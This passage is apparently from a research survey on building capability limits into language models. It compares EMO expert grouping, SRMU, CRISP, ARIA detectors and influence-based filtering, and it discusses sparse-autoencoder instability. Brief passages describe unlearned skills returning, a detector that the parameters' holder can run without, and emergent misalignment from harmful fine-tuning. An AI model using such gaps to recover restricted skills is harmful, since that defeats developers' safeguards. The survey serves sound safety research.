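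In cybersecurity, the same knowledge can help someone attack software or write it safely. If the core learns how memory overwrites work, an attacker can still use that knowledge when the cybersecurity module is off. If the module learns it instead, switching the module off makes the model worse at writing safe code.

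## Drawing the boundary along divisions found in the model

With gradient routing, a developer names the subject, but the unlabelled texts that a module absorbs depend on the network's representations. Other methods rely more on the network to set the boundary. Some change training so that experts form groups without subject labels, some restrict the features most active on unwanted text, and others choose training data by its measured effect on a skill. People still set part of the boundary in each case, usually by choosing examples of what to keep or remove.

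### Experts that share a document

In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) wanted to save memory by letting users load only the experts they need for one purpose. Earlier methods sorted the training data into domains such as mathematics and biomedicine, then trained separate experts on each. Wang and colleagues object that domain labels for a whole training set are hard to obtain, are often ambiguous, and build human biases into the model. A fixed list of domains also makes the model hard to use in a domain that nobody planned for.

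EMO relies on the boundaries between documents instead, because the tokens in a document usually concern the same domain. Suppose the router gives expert $i$ the probability $p_t(i)$ on token $t$ of a document with $T$ tokens. EMO averages these probabilities over the document,

$$\bar p(i) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(i),$$

and puts the $d$ experts with the highest averages into a pool. The router then has to pick the experts for every token in the document from that pool.

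In a document about antibiotics, for example, the word "the" might normally go to an expert on articles and prepositions. If that expert isn't in the pool, an expert that handles the medical content has to process "the" as well. Over many documents, each group of experts should therefore learn most of what it needs to process its own kind of text.

The model has 128 experts in each layer. One is always on, and the router chooses among the other 127. Wang and colleagues drew the pool size $d$ at random for each document, from 8 to 127, so that the model would work with pools of different sizes. The average pool held about 67 experts, which is a fairly loose constraint.

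Wang and colleagues also balanced the load across experts over a much larger batch. Load balancing normally evens out the use of experts over a few documents at a time, which would have pushed each document's tokens towards many different experts. Lasy and colleagues had suggested load balancing as one reason why subjects end up scattered across experts. However, the ordinary model that Wang and colleagues trained for comparison apparently used the same wider balancing and still didn't group its experts by subject, so balancing over small batches can't be the only reason.

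Both models had 14 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active on any token, and were trained on a trillion tokens. Wang and colleagues sorted tokens into 32 clusters by how the router had treated them. The ordinary model's clusters included prepositions, proper names and definite articles. EMO's included health and medicine, US politics, and reviews of films and books, and most tokens from a document fell into the same cluster. They also compared average expert use across 24 human-defined domains. For most pairs of domains, the cosine similarity was above 0.6 in the ordinary model and below 0.4 in EMO, with the clearest separation in later layers.

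EMO therefore arrived at something close to human subjects without any subject labels. People wrote the documents and tend to keep each one to a single subject, which helps explain this result. The comparison shows that the same architecture and data can produce either syntactic or topical groups, depending on a training rule. A developer who wants to follow a network's own divisions can't treat them as fixed, because the developer's choices partly determine them.

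The full EMO model performed about as well as the ordinary one. It scored 0.4 points higher on MMLU (42.8 percent against 42.4), but 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on the other four sets of tests.

### Keeping a group and removing one

To test the groups, Wang and colleagues took 16 subject categories from MMLU and ranked the experts by how strongly the router favoured them on example questions from each category. They kept the top experts in each layer and discarded the rest. EMO's average score fell from 42.8 percent to 41.4 with 32 of the 128 experts, and to 39.9 with 16. The ordinary model lost more than 10 points with 32 experts and about 15 with 16, the latter leaving it close to the chance level of 25 percent. A single example with a few worked questions was enough to choose a good group for EMO.

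A person still decides which use the group is for, and supplies the examples. More importantly for a capability restriction, keeping a group is a different achievement from removing one. Let $E$ be all the experts and $S(A; G)$ the model's score on subject $A$ when only the experts in $G$ remain. Wang and colleagues showed that for many subjects there is a small group $K$ with

$$S(A; K) \approx S(A; E).$$

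To restrict a dangerous skill $B$, a developer needs a group $R$ whose removal satisfies two conditions:

$$S(B; E \setminus R) \approx \text{chance}, \qquad S(C; E \setminus R) \approx S(C; E) \text{ for every kept skill } C.$$

The first result shows that the experts in $K$ are sufficient for a subject, but it doesn't imply either condition. The experts outside $K$ might also be sufficient, in which case deleting $K$ would leave the skill in place.

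Deleting $K$ could also damage other subjects. Sixteen groups of 32 experts have 512 places, but a layer has only 128 experts, so each expert belongs to four groups on average. An expert picked from one group therefore belongs to at least three others on average, or at least one other if each group has 16 experts. A developer could remove only the experts that are specific to one subject, but the published scores don't indicate how much of the model's ability in that subject this would remove.

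Wang and colleagues report no test in which they removed a group of experts and measured what the model had lost. The nearest evidence comes from MMLU's miscellaneous category, which covers no single subject. Small groups from an EMO model trained on 130 billion tokens did worse in this category than models of matching size trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that abilities are localised in particular groups. The result suggests that discarding most of the experts reduces the model's abilities, but it doesn't identify which experts a particular skill depends on.

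They do propose removing experts as a future use. An application for children could leave out the experts associated with gambling or adult content, and a developer could make biomedical experts available only under certain conditions. They have published the model, so other researchers could switch off the experts used most for virology and then test virology, immunology and unrelated subjects. But a dangerous skill is far narrower than an MMLU category, and the 32 experts for biology are presumably used for vaccine research as well as virology.

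A developer might not need to train a new model to get such groups. Wang and colleagues also took an ordinary model trained on a trillion tokens and applied the shared pools only during a final 50 billion tokens. With 32 experts, it scored 38.8 percent on MMLU, compared with 41.4 percent for the model that used pools throughout. Adding the pools late evidently produced some grouping, though less than using them from the start.

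### Pushing some dimensions more than others

Unlearning methods can also use divisions inside the network to decide what to change. RMU pushes a layer's whole activity towards a random target. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* proposes a variant, SRMU, that pushes some dimensions harder than others. Each dimension is one of the numbers that make up the layer's activity, so the "features" in the title are much cruder than those of a sparse autoencoder.

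The method first averages the activity of each dimension over the forget set and over the retain set. If these averages are $v_f$ and $v_r$, the most successful version gives the dimension an importance of

$$I = \log\!\left(1 + \frac{v_f}{v_r + \epsilon}\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. SRMU then scales the importances so that the largest is 1. The target for each dimension is its importance multiplied by a constant and by a random sign.

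A dimension that is three times as active on the forget set has an importance of $\log 4$ before scaling, and one that is equally active on both sets has an importance of $\log 2$, which is half as much. SRMU therefore still pushes shared dimensions a good deal. Dimensions with very low importance have targets near zero, so in principle the method pushes them towards zero rather than leaving them unchanged. This probably matters little in practice, because the model's scores hardly changed when the researchers set every target to zero.

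People supply the same two sets of text as for RMU, and the network's activity determines how hard the method pushes each dimension. The researchers tested this on Zephyr 7B with a low-overlap retain set, Wikitext, and with high-overlap retain sets of harmless text from the same domains as the forget sets. Adaptive RMU, another variant, scales the push to the size of the model's activity. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

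| Retain set | Test | Original | RMU | Adaptive RMU | SRMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low overlap | WMDP-Bio | 64.7 | 28.8 | 25.3 | 28.5 |
| Low overlap | WMDP-Cyber | 44.8 | 28.0 | 26.7 | 25.8 |
| Low overlap | All MMLU subjects | 58.5 | 56.9 | 55.0 | 57.1 |
| High overlap | WMDP-Bio | 64.7 | 48.5 | 49.3 | 38.3 |
| High overlap | WMDP-Cyber | 44.8 | 41.1 | 37.7 | 37.1 |
| High overlap | All MMLU subjects | 58.5 | 51.9 | 51.2 | 52.5 |

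At low overlap, SRMU was barely distinguishable from RMU. At high overlap, it removed much more biology knowledge than either alternative, but its advantage over Adaptive RMU in cybersecurity was less than a point. Removal was still far from complete, since the model kept about a third of its original margin over chance in biology and about 60 percent in cybersecurity. The model also lost 6 points on MMLU.

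A separate test at low overlap supports the idea that selectivity protects general ability. When the researchers gave every dimension the same importance, MMLU fell to 51.7 percent. That version also forgot slightly more, with an average WMDP score of 25.0 percent against 27.2, so poor selectivity does not explain all of the extra damage.

"High overlap" here refers to shared words, not shared structure inside the network. About 21 percent of single words overlapped between the biology sets and about 28 percent between the cybersecurity sets. The main reason to use a retain set from the same domain is to protect the subjects closest to the forget set, but the researchers report only average MMLU scores, which don't show whether SRMU preserved more virology knowledge than RMU did.

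### Finding and suppressing autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders offer finer units than single dimensions. Some methods, such as the one in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025), suppress unwanted features while the model runs but leave the knowledge in the parameters. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the features to decide how to change the parameters, so that the change would remain if the model were published.

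CRISP starts with an existing autoencoder and two collections of text, one to forget and one to retain. For each feature it counts the tokens on which the feature is active in each collection, and keeps the features with the largest difference between the counts. It then calculates how strongly each of these features responds to the two collections,

$$\rho = \frac{\text{total activity on the forget set}}{\text{total activity on the retain set} + \epsilon},$$

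and drops any feature whose ratio is below a threshold.

The second test is necessary because a common feature's counts can differ greatly even when the feature isn't specific to the subject. Suppose a feature for line breaks is active on 5,000 tokens of the forget set and 4,600 of the retain set, while a feature for viral infection is active on 450 and 50. The difference is 400 for both features. If the features are equally strong whenever they are active, the ratios are about 1.1 and 9, so only the feature for viral infection passes a threshold of 3.

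The researchers then train a small set of added parameters to reduce the activity of the selected features on the forget set. Two other terms in the loss keep the model's activity close to the original on the retain set and, to keep its writing coherent, on 20 harmless sentences about related topics. A feature can therefore stay active in harmless contexts, at least those that resemble the retain set.

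Ashuach and colleagues used general biology and ordinary programming, instead of Wikitext, as the retain sets for both CRISP and RMU, and tried 200 settings of each method. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the settings that did best on separate validation questions.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B: original | RMU | CRISP | Gemma 2 2B: original | RMU | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
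| WMDP-Bio | 68.3 | 34.5 | 30.9 | 55.3 | 27.8 | 29.7 |
| School and college biology | 76.8 | 67.8 | 74.1 | 55.3 | 48.8 | 54.5 |
| MMLU after unlearning biology | 61.2 | 59.5 | 60.3 | 46.3 | 42.8 | 46.3 |
| WMDP-Cyber | 41.0 | 33.7 | 29.4 | 33.9 | 28.7 | 27.3 |
| School and college computer science | 54.0 | 55.0 | 53.0 | 39.0 | 36.0 | 38.0 |
| MMLU after unlearning cybersecurity | 61.2 | 61.2 | 58.9 | 46.3 | 44.8 | 46.3 |

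In biology, CRISP removed about as much of the targeted knowledge as RMU and did much less harm to ordinary biology knowledge. Its advantage in cybersecurity is less clear. On Llama, it removed more of the targeted knowledge than RMU but also more general knowledge. The computer science test probably had only about 100 questions, so a difference of one or two points means little.

Ashuach and colleagues report no separate scores for virology or computer security, the subjects that RMU damaged most in 2024. They gave the Gemma and Llama models the openings of harmless sentences about carcinogens and viral replication. The models continued them coherently after CRISP, but their text was repetitive or garbled after RMU. CRISP still lowered the fluency of Llama's writing on biological topics from 1.24 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 2, while RMU lowered it to 0.56. A model can apparently keep its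 multiple-choice scores and still get noticeably worse at writing about a subject.

The selected features mostly concerned viruses, disease transmission and other biological threats. Automated descriptions linked two of those in Gemma to seemingly unrelated subjects, flowers and financial crises, but the flower feature was also active on texts about viral replication, and the financial one on texts about poisoning and terrorism. The autoencoder may have merged unrelated concepts, or the descriptions may have been too narrow. In either case, a boundary drawn around these features doesn't match the boundary of biological danger.

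This dependence on the autoencoder is a general weakness of the approach, because an autoencoder that fails to separate two skills can't provide a boundary between them. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge this and add that some of the knowledge may survive elsewhere in the network. They leave to future work how well the method resists attempts to extract it.

### Features as a detector

Li, Duan and colleagues use the same kind of features for a different purpose in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026). Their method, ARIA, leaves the model unchanged. It trains a simple detector on features from example answers to two sets of questions, those the system should stop answering and those it should still answer. A threshold limits false alarms on the second set. When the detector fires, the system replaces the answer with "I don't know."

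ARIA lowered the WMDP-Cyber scores of two models with about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters from 32 or 33 percent to zero, while their MMLU scores fell by 0.5 and 1.4 points. The zero suggests that ARIA hasn't removed the knowledge in the ordinary sense, because a model that knew nothing and guessed would score about 25 percent. The models scored zero because "I don't know" never matches a correct option. The original models also scored only slightly better than guessing, so there was little knowledge to remove.

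Li, Duan and colleagues then trained the models further, reworded the questions and sampled up to 64 answers per question, but accuracy never rose above 0.25 percent, so the detector is hard to evade in those ways. Someone with the parameters could still run the model without the detector. ARIA is closer to OpenAI's activation classifiers than to unlearning, because it controls access to knowledge that the model still has.

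An advantage of the method is that people can check which features triggered the detector. When it wrongly blocked some MMLU answers, the researchers traced several of the errors to features that respond to writing style. One feature was active on confident openings such as "The correct answer is", which were common in the cybersecurity examples but are unrelated to the subject.

CRISP could go wrong in the same way, because it also selects features by comparing two collections of text. If the forget set contains scientific papers and the retain set contains web pages, features for academic prose will look specific to the forbidden subject. Developers can reduce this risk by matching the style of the two sets. They can also read the list of selected features before suppressing them, which isn't possible with RMU because it produces no such list.

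Features can also mark a behaviour that doesn't correspond to any subject. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) looks for patterns inside robot-control models that recur when a robot behaves unreliably, and uses them as targets for unlearning. People still have to identify the unreliable behaviour, but they don't have to name a topic.

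### Filtering by measured influence

A developer could also decide what to leave out of the training data based on how it affects the model. Attribution methods estimate which training examples improve a skill, whatever the examples are about. Influence functions, the best-known kind, estimate the effect of giving one example slightly more weight. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) explains that they do this without retraining the model.

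Let $f(\theta)$ be the model's score on the skill and $\ell(z, \theta)$ its loss on document $z$. If $\theta$ minimises the average training loss, the influence of $z$ is

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z, \theta).$$

The last factor describes how changing the parameters would affect the loss on $z$. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction, so its inverse reduces movement in directions that would sharply increase the loss on other documents. The first factor measures how much the resulting movement would improve the skill.

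Calculating this exactly is impossible for a large model. With 1.8 billion parameters, $H$ would have more than $3 \times 10^{18}$ entries. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) notes that the size of language models and their training data makes the method difficult to use for pretraining, although approximations have given useful results. The paper applies one approximation to a much smaller problem, removing noisy examples from a dataset of people's preferences between answers.

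An invented example shows what measured influence could catch. Imagine a model with two parameters, one for reasoning about computer memory and one for the vocabulary of security. Writing exploits improves three times as fast with the first as with the second, so $\nabla f = (3, 1)$. A tutorial on copying text in the C programming language would move the parameters by $(2, 0)$, and a news story about a hacker's trial would move them by $(0, 2)$. Their influences are

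$$3 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 0 = 6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 3 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot 2 = 2.$$

A topic classifier would probably remove the news story and keep the tutorial, although the tutorial contributes three times as much to the dangerous skill.

Removing the tutorial could also weaken ordinary debugging. If debugging depends only on the first parameter, with a gradient of $(3, 0)$, the tutorial's influence on it is also 6. A developer could score each document by its influence on the dangerous skill minus its influence on the skills worth keeping, but the tutorial would then score zero and stay in the data. Influence scores can show that one document supports both skills, which a topic label can't, but developers can't use them to remove one skill and keep the other.

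People also have to supply the test that defines $f$. If the test consists of multiple-choice questions about facts, the method will find documents that teach those facts and may miss those that teach laboratory technique. The developer also needs a model with enough of the skill to measure, so influence estimates from models as small as Rathi and Radford's would provide little information about dangerous abilities.

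Rathi and Radford only suggest such a filter for pretraining data, and the 2026 tests concern later training and target behaviour rather than skills. *Concept Influence* ranks the model's internal features by their influence on an "evil" trait, then removes all the training examples associated with the top ones. Removing these examples affected the trait more than removing those associated with features chosen by ordinary influence functions. The highest-ranked feature concerned statements about slavery and race relations, and almost all the examples that activated it came from the data written to induce the trait.

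*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful examples makes a model behave badly more generally. It removes the most or least influential examples and retrains the model 12 times for each filter, varying the starting point and data order. It compares these filters with WildGuard, a classifier that judges whether text is harmful. Influence estimates from half of the test questions worked as well as estimates from all of them, so the estimates weren't tied to the exact wording of the test.

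A similar comparison for a dangerous skill learned in pretraining would take much more compute, because every retraining run would start from scratch. But it would show whether measured influence makes a better boundary than a topic label.

### The methods compared

A developer who needs evidence that a method removes knowledge from the parameters currently has to choose CRISP or SRMU. The changes in the table are in percentage points.

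| Method | Source of the boundary | Human input | Evidence of removal | Cost to kept skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMO | Groups of experts that form around documents | Document boundaries; examples of the intended use | None reported | About 1 point on a subject with 32 of 128 experts kept; cost of removing a group unknown |
| SRMU | Dimensions more active on the forget set | Forget and retain sets | Near chance on WMDP at low overlap, partial at high overlap | 1.4 points on MMLU at low overlap, 6 at high |
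| CRISP | Autoencoder features more active on the forget set | Forget and retain sets; sentences for coherence | Within 6 points of chance on WMDP; resistance to extraction untested | 1 to 3 points on ordinary biology; less fluent writing |
| ARIA | Autoencoder features that predict forbidden answers | Example questions; limit on false alarms | None, since the parameters don't change | 0.5 to 1.4 points on MMLU |
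| Filtering by influence | Estimated effect of each example on a score | A test of the skill; a cut-off | Tested on behavioural traits, not on a dangerous skill | Unknown for a dangerous skill |

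## The argument for native bounds, premise by premise

When a method draws its boundary from inside the model, people still supply examples or a test. Someone who favours native bounds can accept this and argue that the resulting boundary is still better than a subject label. The argument has five premises.

1. A dangerous skill depends on certain structures inside the model, such as particular features, neurons or experts.
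2. These structures don't coincide with the ones that serve any human subject.
3. A limit stated as a subject therefore removes too much, too little, or both.
4. Researchers can identify the structures without relying on the subject.
5. People can check a limit on the structures, and the limit stays valid.

If all five premises hold, developers should define restrictions in terms of the model's own representations. The evidence is much stronger for the premises that criticize subject categories than for those about representations.

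### The case against subjects

Every skill depends on some internal structure, since deleting the whole network would remove it. The premise is useful only if the structure is small and the skill can't return without it. Zhou and colleagues destroyed programming ability by switching off code neurons, but these made up a tenth of the total, and retraining might still have brought the skill back. A developer could add every part from which the network might rebuild the skill, but the list would then include much of what the model uses for other things.

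The mismatch between structures and subjects is well supported for ordinary text models. But it isn't inherent to networks, because gradient routing and EMO both produced groupings closer to human subjects. A defender of native bounds can reply that these methods separated broad subjects, while a dangerous skill is much narrower and may draw on several subjects.

It doesn't strictly follow that subject limits fail. A data filter acts before the network has any structures, so its errors come from the difference between text about a skill and text that teaches it. But separate evidence supports the conclusion, including the loss of introductory virology under RMU and the algorithms that models reinvented after unlearning.

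A more serious gap is that flaws in subject limits don't make native bounds better. Let $S$ be the structures that the dangerous skill depends on, $T$ the structures that a subject limit disables, and $W$ the structures that wanted skills depend on. The subject limit damages $T \cap W$ and misses $S \setminus T$. A native bound on $S$ misses none of $S$, but it damages $S \cap W$, which could be the larger loss. In cybersecurity, $S \cap W$ might include most of the model's understanding of software. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that wanted skills depend little on the dangerous structures, and this will be true for only some dangerous skills.

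### Larger dictionaries, different features

Sparse autoencoders are the main tool for finding structures without naming a subject, because they learn from a model's activity alone. They would support the argument best if each model had one correct list of features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether such a list exists. They call a list canonical if it is unique, complete and made of features that don't break down further.

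They compared autoencoders whose dictionaries, or sets of features, differed in size. For one layer of GPT-2 Small, the dictionaries ranged from 768 features to 98,304. They added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured how well the result reconstructed the layer's activity. Some additions improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Others made it worse because they duplicated information the smaller dictionary already had.

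The larger dictionaries were more complete, but many of their features combined simpler ones. When the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the features, a feature for Einstein broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

Leask and colleagues explain this with the example of coloured shapes. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger dictionary might have nine, one for each combination, and use only one. Training penalises active features, so if each adds $\lambda$ to the loss, a blue square adds $2\lambda$ with the small dictionary and $\lambda$ with the large one, for an equally good reconstruction. The large dictionary may therefore contain a "blue square" feature even if the network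 represents colour and shape separately.

This affects what a developer can restrict. To block blue squares with the small dictionary, the developer might close "blue", which also blocks blue circles and blue triangles. The large dictionary allows a more exact restriction. But to block everything blue, the developer has to close only one feature in the small dictionary and three in the large one, and overlooking any of the three leaves a gap.

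A feature that looks complete can also have gaps. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a feature in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B that seemed to detect words beginning with S but didn't respond to "short". A narrower feature for that word responded instead and also carried information about its first letter. Switching off the narrower feature strongly affected the model's ability to name the letter. When the researchers first removed its component in the "starts with S" direction, switching off the rest had little effect.

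They call this absorption, and it happens for the same reason as in the blue square example, because training penalizes two active features more than one. They found it in all of the hundreds of autoencoders they tested, and changing the dictionary size or the sparsity didn't eliminate it. A limit on a feature for viral transmission could similarly miss a well-known virus that has its own feature. Simple probes detected first letters more reliably than any autoencoder feature did, but a probe needs examples labelled according to a human category.

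### The same data, different features

Retraining an autoencoder of the same size also changes the list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which sets their starting parameters. They matched the features one to one and counted a match as shared if the cosine between the two features' directions was at least 0.7.

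For Pythia 160M, a small model, only 42 percent of about 33,000 features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, 30 percent were shared. Even with nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in any one had no match in the other eight. Many unmatched features were still easy to interpret, so a single run misses features that people would recognise as meaningful.

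Training on more data makes the lists more alike, but not identical. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders with a reference version trained on activity from 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2 percent with 5 million tokens to 29 percent with 50 million. Reconstruction quality was already close to the reference at the smaller amounts, so two autoencoders can describe a layer about equally well with different features. Of the paper's eight tests, unlearning was the most sensitive to the autoencoder's configuration, so how it is configured could also determine how well a restriction works.

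### Units that suit the purpose

A restriction may not need canonical units. Leask and colleagues suggest trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, and Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activity rather than a universal list of features. Police districts and drainage basins divide the same city differently because they serve different purposes. A developer needs units that block the dangerous skill and spare the rest, and CRISP's results on biology suggest that an ordinary autoencoder can provide fairly good units. This is a strong reply, but it means the developer's purpose decides which division to use.

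There is also evidence that the instability is less severe than it looks. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 with different seeds. About 52 percent of features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. They used smaller dictionaries and a looser matching rule than Paulo and Belrose, which may explain part of the difference in results.

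Removing the stable features also harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to superficial details such as punctuation and word fragments.

The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they covered much the same subspace in every run. A subspace is the set of all directions one can make by combining some starting directions. Different starting directions can produce the same subspace, and deleting it has the same effect whichever ones a developer uses. A limit stated as a subspace therefore doesn't depend on which individual features a particular run found.

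However, the subspace in this experiment was large. The unstable features occupied about 60 percent of the layer's dimensions, as measured by effective rank, so deleting the whole subspace would remove most of the layer. A capability restriction needs a small subspace for one skill, and Gerasimov and colleagues didn't test whether such a subspace would reproduce. They also measured the features' importance on ordinary text, where a rare dangerous skill would hardly matter.

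Longer training didn't eliminate unstable features, whose share levelled off at about 8 percent. An older type of autoencoder had almost none, but it captured only 83 percent of the variation in the layer's activity, compared with 89 percent for the main type. A limit stated in its features would leave the other 17 percent uncovered. Gerasimov and colleagues also built a dictionary from features that had reappeared across runs, and after brief further training it was nearly as accurate as an ordinary one. This requires several autoencoders, but it is probably the best option for a developer who wants a limit that others can reproduce.

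The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are units that can be identified without an autoencoder, and anyone with the model's parameters will find the same ones. Herbst and colleagues compared 12 models on 58 concepts and found that individual neurons tracked concepts more cleanly inside experts than in ordinary networks, especially when the router picked a smaller share of the experts. But Lasy and colleagues found that whole experts often combine unrelated functions, which makes them rather crude units.

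### From units to harms

Once researchers have a set of units, someone has to decide which ones to restrict. They can't make that decision from the units alone, because people define harm by its effects on the world. They also have to map the model's divisions onto human descriptions of harm, which is the translation problem. CRISP, for example, needs a forget set to choose among an autoencoder's features.

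The best reply is that making this choice requires a purpose but not a subject category. A developer could test whether the model can produce a working exploit and restrict the units it needs to do so, whatever subjects those units are used for. This is enough to defend the premise as stated, but any faults in the test would then carry over to the limit.

Even a perfect test can leave a hard choice, as an invented case shows. Suppose a model has one feature for spreading processes, active whenever something passes from host to host and each new host can pass it on. The feature serves epidemics, computer worms and rumours. Among other things, the model uses it to estimate how many new hosts each host produces at the start:

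$$R = c\,p\,d,$$

where $c$ is the number of contacts per unit of time, $p$ is the chance that a contact passes the thing on, and $d$ is how long a host keeps spreading it. A disease with 10 contacts a day, a 5 percent chance of transmission and six infectious days has $R = 3$. A worm that tries 600 machines an hour, succeeds on 1 percent and runs for half an hour before someone removes it also has $R = 3$, and so does a rumour that people tell to six others a day for two days if a quarter of the listeners repeat it. In a simple model where all hosts mix evenly, each of these dies out once more than $1 - 1/R$ of the hosts, or two-thirds, are immune.

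| Process | What closing the feature costs | What leaving it open permits |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemics | Estimates of how many people to vaccinate | Planning an outbreak that outpaces the response |
| Computer worms | Advice on how many machines to patch, and how fast | Designing a worm to spread faster than people can patch |
| Rumours | Advice on where a correction would help most | Planning a disinformation campaign |

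A subject limit would handle this badly. If the developer removed biology, the model would still have learned the feature from computer worms and rumours, and someone who wanted the epidemic calculation could ask about a rumour with the same numbers. Closing the feature would block all these uses, but it would also take the calculation away from health departments and network administrators, who probably need it far more often than attackers do.

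The feature can't separate the two groups, because both use the same calculation. The developer could instead block a combination, such as the spreading feature together with one for altering a virus's genes. This would spare most harmless uses, but the developer would have picked the second feature because people consider such alterations dangerous. The limit would again be a human category, though a much narrower one than biology. It might also have gaps. If a feature for measles already included the idea of spreading, the separate spreading feature would not activate for measles, and the limit would miss it.

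### Naming machine concepts

Part of the difficulty is vocabulary. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, and proposes new words for concepts that only one of them has. It also proposes renaming machine concepts that seem to match human ones. A unit that tracks whether a review is positive would become "sentiment" with a subscript M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment. Giving the spreading feature its own name would similarly discourage a developer from assuming that it covered epidemiology and nothing else.

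They consider the objection that existing words are enough. They accept that a long description may be possible for any concept, but argue that a short word is easier to reuse and combine with others. They also acknowledge that people can refer to a concept without understanding it.

Their main example of people learning a machine concept comes from chess. Schut and colleagues extracted unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero, which plays at a superhuman level, and taught them to four top grandmasters. This shows that people can learn at least some machine concepts. But chess has an agreed measure of success, and the learners were among the best players in the world. An official trying to learn a biological concept from a model would have no such measure and probably much less expertise.

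Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tried the idea on Gemma 3 4B. For each of seven properties, such as flattery or brevity, they added a new word and trained only the numbers that represent it on example answers with that property. Including the word in a request closed an average of 92 percent of the gap between the model's usual answers and the examples. They then asked the model what each word meant and used its description in place of the word. The descriptions closed 83 percent of the gap on average, but only 32 percent for a word that meant using "like" very often.

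Some of the model's explanations worked for reasons people would not guess. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that stood for single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" shortened its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The request also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. An official who read that a developer had restricted "lack" answers would not guess that this meant short ones.

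People had chosen nearly all the properties in these experiments, so the results mostly show a model learning human concepts rather than people learning the model's. Adding a new word also can't restrict a skill, because the rest of the model stays the same. Naming could help people discuss a native bound, and replacing a name with its description helps check whether the description is accurate. But a developer would need another method to enforce the bound.

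### Whether a limit carries over to another model

The translation would be worth more effort if people could reuse it across models. That might be possible if the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) is correct that networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even if they learn from different kinds of data.

To test this, researchers show images to a vision model and their captions to a language model, then compare the models' representations. Mutual nearest neighbours measures how often the two models place the same items closest to a given item. Centered kernel alignment compares how similar each model makes all pairs of items. Both measures tend to rise as the language models get better.

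Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that part of this rise is an artefact. Wider models have more dimensions, which raises some similarity scores even for unrelated representations. Deeper models have more layers, and since researchers usually report the best-matching pair of layers, more layers mean more chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the items in one model many times and recalculating the score. If $s$ is the real score and $\tau$ is a value that only about 5 percent of shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is

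$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right).$$

After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its centered kernel alignment with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When alignment was measured by mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

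Whether models converge on large-scale structure is still disputed. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, found that agreement also grows for minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the items. They take this as large-scale convergence, although the result weakened when they required the lengths of the links to match. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that about 88 percent of the shared links in their own comparison joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the trees mostly repeat the local result. They also dispute part of the correction by Gröger and colleagues, because centered kernel alignment kept its trend with model size when they compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching ones. They therefore consider large-scale convergence an open question.

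*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the more basic objection that the hypothesis lacks a criterion for what a representation is about, and that an apparent shared representation may be a spurious correlation. Convergence between models also wouldn't bring them closer to human concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap between people and machines to widen as machines surpass human abilities.

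If models' representations match on neighbours but not on distances, a developer could reuse a set of example texts to find the corresponding region in a new model. A particular direction or numerical threshold would probably not carry over, and OpenAI already has to train new activation classifiers for each model. The set of example texts is therefore close to a forget set, which subject-based methods also use.

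Models also agree less on fine distinctions. Shi and colleagues explain that when researchers use more items, each item's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it, and the models agree on fewer of them. Separating work on transmissible viruses from work on vaccines requires such fine distinctions. But the studies compared images with captions, so two language models might agree more closely on scientific text.

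### Further training

A native bound may also fail within one model when its training continues. Suppose a developer builds in a step that always deletes the direction $f$ from a layer's activity. Every later activity $h'$ then satisfies

$$f \cdot h' = 0,$$

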